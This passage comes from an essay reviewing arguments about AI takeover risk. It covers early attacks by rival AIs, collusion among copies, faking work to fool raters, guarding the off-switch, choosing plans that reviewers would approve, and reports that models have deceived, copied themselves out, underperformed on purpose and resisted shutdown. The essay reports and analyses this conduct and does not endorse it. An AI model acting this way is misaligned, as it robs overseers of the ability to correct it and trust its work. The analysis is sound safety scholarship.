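Rivals can also encourage an AI to attack early. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now, which would rise to 20% if it prepared for another year. Without rivals, it does better to wait. But if there is an 80% chance that a rival will move first and ruin its plans, waiting reduces its chance to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so it does better to act now. Sotala uses similar reasoning to argue that an AI might attack even when it expects to fail. An early attack is less likely to succeed, but it could still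 kill a great many people.

Herd worries about such a catastrophe even if every AI obeys its owner. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first to attack would probably be the most ruthless. A commenter objected that this conflicts with Herd's claim that a pivotal act would be difficult. If the first attacker can win and stop everyone else from building a rival, the commenter argued, the attack does what a pivotal act is meant to do, and a well-meaning group could have done it sooner. Herd replied that an act can be possible but so bloody that decent people put it off until it is too late. He later concluded that the world could survive a handful of such AIs under different governments, though not indefinitely.

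The AIs that were supposed to check one another might also cooperate against people. Yudkowsky argues that humans would have no part in any agreement between superintelligences, because such agreements require each side to be able to predict what the other will do.

Even without early attacks or collusion, more systems mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of starting a catastrophe in any one year, independently of the others and of earlier years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

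1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

For ten systems over ten years, each with a 1% chance per year, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on what the systems do to each other.

| Assumption | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| One system, 1% a year | 9.6% |
| Ten independent systems, 1% a year each | 63% |
| Ten systems, and deterrence halves each one's chance | 39% |
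| Ten systems, and rivals stop nine out of ten attempts | 9.5% |
| Ten systems that always act together | 9.6% |

Rivals have to prevent about nine catastrophes out of ten to make a world with ten systems as safe as a world with one, so deterrence that halves the danger from each system falls far short. If the number of systems keeps growing, rivals have to prevent an even larger share. *AGI Ruin* describes a future in which weaker and weaker groups become able to build an AI that could destroy the world. If the number of systems doubled every two years, starting from ten, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 99.8% without deterrence.

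The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that all ten systems fail at the same moment. That means fewer separate occasions for a catastrophe, but it leaves no other system to stop one. A yearly chance may also be the wrong measure of the danger. If there is a 1% chance that every system has the same hidden flaw, and otherwise all of them are safe, the total risk is 1% no matter how many systems people build or how long they run them.

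A world with many powerful AIs could also suffer a catastrophe that no single AI could cause. Bales describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and the spread of dangerous weapons could make each other worse until civilisation could not recover. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. Premise 4 is about what one AI could do, so this scenario isn't evidence for it, but it is a reason not to treat a multipolar world as safe just because premise 4 might be false there.

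### Whether many copies count as one actor

The calculations above depend on how many actors there are, which is difficult to count because a company can run a million copies of one model at once. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people might control them and use them for different purposes. She adds that this is what usually happens with new technologies.

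However, copies of a model are more alike than soldiers with the same rifle. They have had the same training, so they probably share weaknesses and may make the same decision in the same situation without discussing it. They may also share aims, but this is less certain than it sounds. Taylor observes that many human values are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who holds them. Everyone wants food in their own stomach, which can make two hungry people fight over a loaf. Likewise, two copies that each want to finish their own task could compete for the same computers, but if both wanted a particular law to pass, they would have good reason to cooperate.

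If one company can send an update to every copy of the AI, anyone who controls that company's servers controls all the copies, whatever their current users want. The same arrangement would make it easier to switch them off together.

Researchers could test whether copies of a model behave as one actor by assigning them to opposing sides in a simulated negotiation or a computer security contest. If the copies kept their own side's secrets and reported each other's cheating, counting them separately would be reasonable. If they helped each other against the people they were working for, a world with four leading models and millions of copies of each would have at most four AI actors, and perhaps fewer if different models also cooperated.

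## Why being able to cause a catastrophe does not show that an AI would

Shah granted that an AI able to perform a pivotal act could also cause a catastrophe, but asked why it would try to. He complained that the answers he got were circular. The people who answered him described an AI that plans very well, supposed that it had a misaligned goal, and concluded that it would plan to kill anyone in its way. This argument shows that such an AI would be dangerous if it had a misaligned goal, but gives no reason to expect that it would have one.

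The day before Shah made this charge, Shah and Yudkowsky had discussed a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by planning ahead. Yudkowsky said it would remove humans because they were in the way of its goal, just as it stamps on enemies in Super Mario Brothers. Shah agreed that it would if the goal was misaligned, but asked what the goal was and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky could say only that the goal would roughly match high scores in training. He thought it would be very hard to guess more, just as someone who knew only that evolution rewards passing on genes could hardly have guessed what humans would be like. Shah accepted that the lack of a concrete story doesn't make anyone safe.

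Suppose an AI with these abilities and a misaligned goal has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 10% of AIs with these abilities had misaligned goals, the overall risk from each would be 9%, and if 80% did, it would be 72%. The circular answer supports the 90% figure but doesn't show whether the share of misaligned AIs is closer to 10% or 80%.

### Reasons to expect a misaligned goal

Shah listed four arguments that do address the question, though he did not say he agreed with them:

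- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned with what people want.
- The feedback people give in training probably describes the wrong goal, and even small errors are fatal.
- Many misaligned goals fit even good feedback, because an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.
- Humans are the only example of an intelligence that understands its own strategic position, and they do not pursue what evolution selected them for.

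The large number of possible bad goals is, by itself, weak evidence that an AI would have one, because developers don't choose goals at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but that doesn't make the next newspaper likely to be gibberish, because journalists don't choose letters at random.

Good behaviour is limited evidence that an AI is aligned, because a misaligned AI could pretend to be. If both would pass every test, passing doesn't change the odds that an AI is aligned. But this argument doesn't show that those odds were low to begin with.

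Yudkowsky returned to Shah's question in February 2022 because he was unhappy that their conversation had ended without an answer. His answer develops the arguments about evolution and feedback.

### When abilities carry over and aims don't

Yudkowsky's first claim is that training an AI on an objective gives it aims that happened to go with that objective during training, rather than the objective itself. A powerful enough AI will eventually face very different conditions, and Yudkowsky expects its abilities to keep working there long after its aims have stopped matching the objective. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans built Moon rockets without much thought for how many descendants this would bring them.

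Soares had suggested in November that the difference arises because every problem an AI faces in training rewards good general methods of thinking, which have a fairly simple mathematical form. Human values, he said, have no such simple form, and most of the problems don't depend on them. Shah replied that a great deal about human values is implicit in the text on the internet, and that training on human feedback is not so far removed from those values. He would not be hugely shocked if an AI picked up the right aim from safe training tasks alone, but he was not confident that such training was either safe or unsafe.

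The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, which Ngo had pointed out to Yudkowsky that September. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Language models, however, learn early in training what helpfulness and honesty mean, so later training can draw on those concepts. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI may understand a concept without caring about it. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that optimising hard for something produces things that correlate with it in context rather than the thing itself.

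Small experiments show that an AI can carry its skills into a new setting but pursue the wrong aim there. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this system was very simple and that broad training leaves less room for such mistakes. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be foolish. That is a good reason to expect fewer crude errors, but it is less reassuring about situations that no training can include, such as a real chance to take over.

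One commenter suggested that bad aims could instead come from stories about treacherous AIs. Training text includes many of them, and a model that learns to predict text also learns to play characters. Another commenter doubted that the stories matter much, because a model would have to go from describing treachery to carrying it out, and an AI capable of that could probably think of treachery without them.

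### When the feedback itself is wrong

Yudkowsky's second claim is that an AI could learn its objective perfectly and still be dangerous. People who rate an AI's work make systematic mistakes, such as treating losses differently from equal gains. An AI that correctly works out what produces high ratings will learn those mistakes too. If it finds that fooling the raters raises its score, it has understood the objective correctly. It could raise the score further by taking physical control of the ratings, so Yudkowsky thinks a perfect match with this objective would be fatal.

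Suppose an AI can either try to fix a program honestly, which works half the time, or write something that only looks like a fix. Raters give ten points for anything they believe works and nothing otherwise. The fake fools them 70% of the time, so it earns seven points on average, while an honest attempt earns five if the raters always judge honest work correctly. More training on the same ratings would make the AI fake its work more reliably.

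Shah had asked in November why people could not use other AIs to help them judge, so that the supervisor would be smarter than the AI it supervised. He acknowledged that a smarter supervisor could still be fooled, just as a student can get away with plagiarism under a smarter teacher because the student knows how the essay was produced. He thought research could probably solve this, for example by having AIs argue against each other or by learning to read their internal workings. In the program example, a supervisor who caught the fake 60% of the time would reduce the fake's average score to four points and make honesty the better choice. So supervision can help without being perfect, but it has to improve as the AI gets better at faking.

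Yudkowsky claims that an AI that fails to learn its training objective will have some other aim, and that one that learns it exactly will have an objective full of human error. But neither claim shows how far the resulting aim will be from what people want, or whether the difference would lead to a catastrophe. An AI might also learn roughly what the raters meant, rather than exactly what produced their ratings or something unrelated. Yudkowsky says he was the first to propose aiming for this, around 2001, and that he never found a reliable way to do it. Shah thought it might happen without any special method, because a sufficiently advanced AI would already understand the concepts involved.

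Shah told Yudkowsky and Soares that he could usually agree that people would have to solve each difficulty they raised to *guarantee* safety, but he did not see why failing to solve it would mean near-certain death. Yudkowsky thought people normally underestimate hard projects by reasoning this way. Both attitudes are reasonable for some projects, but nobody has yet built an AI of the kind they were discussing, so there is no track record to show which attitude fits here.

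### What planning backward contributes

Planning backward from a goal doesn't determine what the goal is, but it makes some steps likely whatever the goal is. Each backward step adds an action's preconditions to the list of things that must be true. If an AI has to be switched on to act, "the AI is switched on" will be on that list for every goal that requires it to act. Money, computers and people's cooperation will often be on the list too, because so many actions require them. Researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence.

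The overlap doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to resist anyone. A STRIPS planner that was already switched on would never guard its switch, because it assumes that nobody else changes anything. An AI has a reason to guard its switch only if its world model includes people who might turn it off, and guarding the switch is also risky. If there is a 1% chance that people would turn the AI off before it finished, and a 5% chance that they would catch it tampering and stop it, the AI is more likely to finish if it leaves the switch alone.

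In his notes on the September debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares illustrated the worry with a laser. A plan for hitting a small, distant target with a laser must include ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it if there are mirrors. Fog stands for people shutting an AI down, and mirrors for people changing its goal. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these, which Soares considered a very unnatural request. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, such planning also leads naturally to preventing people from filling the room with fog.

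MIRI's researchers had tried to describe an AI that would be an exception to this. They call an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, even when its makers got its goal slightly wrong. They looked for a goal that would make an AI accept being shut down without trying to bring the shutdown about. Some attempts gave the AI a reason to persuade people to press the shutdown button, and others made it willing to bet at absurd odds that nobody would. Soares said they had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and good planning was only superficial, and had failed. Their failure is evidence that corrigibility is hard to write down as a quantity to maximise, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples.

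### From useful subgoals to seizing power

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs much more. According to Thorstad, it runs together three claims:

- Some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

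Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if there were no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI could find power useful and still care too much about other things to take it from everyone.

Showing that an AI is misaligned also doesn't show that it would cause a catastrophe. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but poses little threat. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad finds no example of AI training going wrong to anything like that degree.

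Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who include both Shah and Critch. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The theorem defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. V\*(*s*) is the most reward it can collect from *s* onward, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions it might have. A state is therefore powerful if an agent there can do well under many different reward functions.

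In a simple case, a very patient agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutting down is best only when it has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 99 other states instead of three, staying on is best in 99% of cases. The theorem is a more general version of this result, in which options that keep more possibilities open tend to be best.

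Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to taking everyone else's resources is only a conjecture. He also argues that power in the theorem's sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and that an agent that wants to save whales would seek it too.

The second objection is that if counting states predicted behaviour, the danger would be easy to remove. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had 300 states and there were only three outside it, the best state would be in Dreamland about 99% of the time. Thorstad expects the reply that a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much the same. If so, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does, so it can't show that the agent would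 avoid shutdown either.

Thorstad's third objection seems the strongest. The theorem counts ways of swapping rewards between states, but this doesn't show that the agent could easily have had the swapped rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging those numbers would make Thorstad a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad only narrowly avoided becoming one. How likely an agent is to have particular values depends on which values its upbringing or training tends to produce. The same objection applies to the argument that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.

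But Thorstad's bank example works only because Thorstad has other values that forbid the robbery. Shah was asking whether an AI would have such values. As evidence that it might, Thorstad cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but a model that intended to deceive people would give the same answer. Thorstad therefore shows that the leading arguments leave out a necessary step, but not that AI systems will be safe.

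### Which aims would be safe enough

If an AI must have exactly the right values, almost any error in training is alarming. Carlsmith thinks this standard applies only to an AI that people let reshape the whole future in pursuit of a long-term goal. He accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values could leave a future with almost nothing people care about. But he also wants to avoid a takeover by an AI with perfect long-term values, which would still have reason to take over the world.

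Carlsmith proposes aiming for AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI mainly needs to reject opportunities to "go rogue", for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. It doesn't need the right vision of humanity's future to do this, just as an honest accountant doesn't need one to refuse to steal. The AI's reasons for refusing could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refuses whenever it gets a dangerous opportunity. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier that makes strange mistakes on specially designed pictures but is reliable enough for ordinary use.

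He argues that an AI's decision to go rogue depends on how satisfied it is with the best safe option, how averse it is to the means of going rogue, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the resulting power. So an AI with strange ambitions could still be safe if it were content with its work or strongly averse to deception.

Ngo had similarly suggested to Yudkowsky that training on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that rules cope badly with a complicated world, because a rule book would need a separate entry for nearly every situation, while a simple goal can produce whatever complicated behaviour a situation requires. This is a good objection to replacing goals with rules entirely, which Ngo agreed would not work. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's proposal, because his AI would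 still plan towards the goals in its instructions and would need firm limits only on certain kinds of action.

Carlsmith himself raises a harder problem for his view. A planner with long-term aims may find a harmful route that its limits don't cover. For example, an AI that would never lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. An AI might also pretend to accept its limits during training, or apply them wrongly the first time it has a real chance to take over. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about relying on such limits in AI smarter than people, but he still calls doing so extremely dangerous. He wants people to use early, moderately capable AI to find a better approach.

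Shah hoped that an AI could instead learn what people want. One design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the AI uncertain about its true goal and has it treat human behaviour as evidence of what that goal is. Such an AI would ask useful questions and avoid irreversible actions while it was unsure. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would stop deferring to people once it had learned enough. If it had started with the wrong assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want, it would by then be confidently pursuing the wrong goal. He and Shah agreed that an AI could plan powerfully while wanting to learn what is good, and that the difficulty is giving it that aim.

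### An AI that only writes plans

People could also try to make an AI's bad aims harmless by having it write plans for humans to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this helped very little. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

Ngo suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But someone could describe the real world to it as its next hypothetical, and its plans would be as dangerous as any other planner's. Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI designing molecular machines.

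Reading an AI's plans before carrying them out is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful plans and careful reviewers would miss the danger in 1% of them. If an AI produced one of these plans by accident, the reviewers would have a 99% chance of catching it. But an AI that wanted to cause harm and could predict the reviewers' reactions would choose one of the ten they would approve.

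Shah had at first taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan powerful enough to build such machines would be dangerous whoever wrote it, which seemed obviously false to him if the planner had good motives. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with enough extra intelligence, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens in control. Soares said he could help aliens but would not want to, and Yudkowsky gave much the same answer. Shah then realised Yudkowsky had meant that reading a plan adds no safety when a superintelligence with bad aims has chosen it to be convincing.

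Soares also agreed that an AI which both reliably wrote plans for reaching a given goal and left people able to correct it would solve most of the problem. He thought the hard part was getting a powerful planner to aim at that. Shah endorsed this. By the end, they agreed that the danger of a plan-only system depends on its aims, but still disagreed about how hard it would be to get the aims right.

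### Putting a number on it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate the danger by dividing the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigning each a probability. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

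| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, plans, and understands power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive versions that do | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
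| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Halving any one of them would halve the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would increase it to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 1.8%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. To get there by changing the probability of only one premise, he would have had to raise the third or the fifth from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases in several premises would also be enough. Someone who now considered the first two premises certain, given how fast AI has improved, would get 9.9% without changing any of Carlsmith's views about aims.

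Carlsmith called his original estimate highly unstable. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for its total. Thorstad's criticisms mainly concern the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith's figures put the chance that both are true at 26%, and a reader who cut that to 5% because of Thorstad's paper would get a total of about 1%.

### Evidence from the behaviour of existing models

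Existing AI systems do sometimes exploit mistakes in what people reward, earning the reward without doing what their makers wanted. Thorstad mentions one that was rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

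More advanced models have been willing to deceive people, copy themselves out of their developers' control, underperform on purpose and resist being shut down. Carlsmith thinks their reasons were mostly recognisable, such as completing a task, being helpful or playing a character, though some may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. When he wrote his essay, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

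Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Both should count, but good behaviour is informative only if a misaligned model would probably have behaved worse. A misaligned model too weak to pretend probably would, but one that knows people are testing it is much less likely to.

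One risk of Carlsmith's proposal is that a model with strong scruples might secretly do poor work on a task it disapproved of instead of openly refusing. Developers could check for this by giving a model the same task with different stated purposes and comparing the results.

A model that games its score, as the tomato-watering system did, might do nothing worse, since cheating on a test doesn't require control of the world. The greater danger is that the same habit would lead more capable models to seize control of the grading. Evaluators could look for early signs of this by giving a model an easy way to cheat and, separately, a way to stop people from correcting its score. A model that often cheated but never interfered with corrections would be much less worrying than one that did both.
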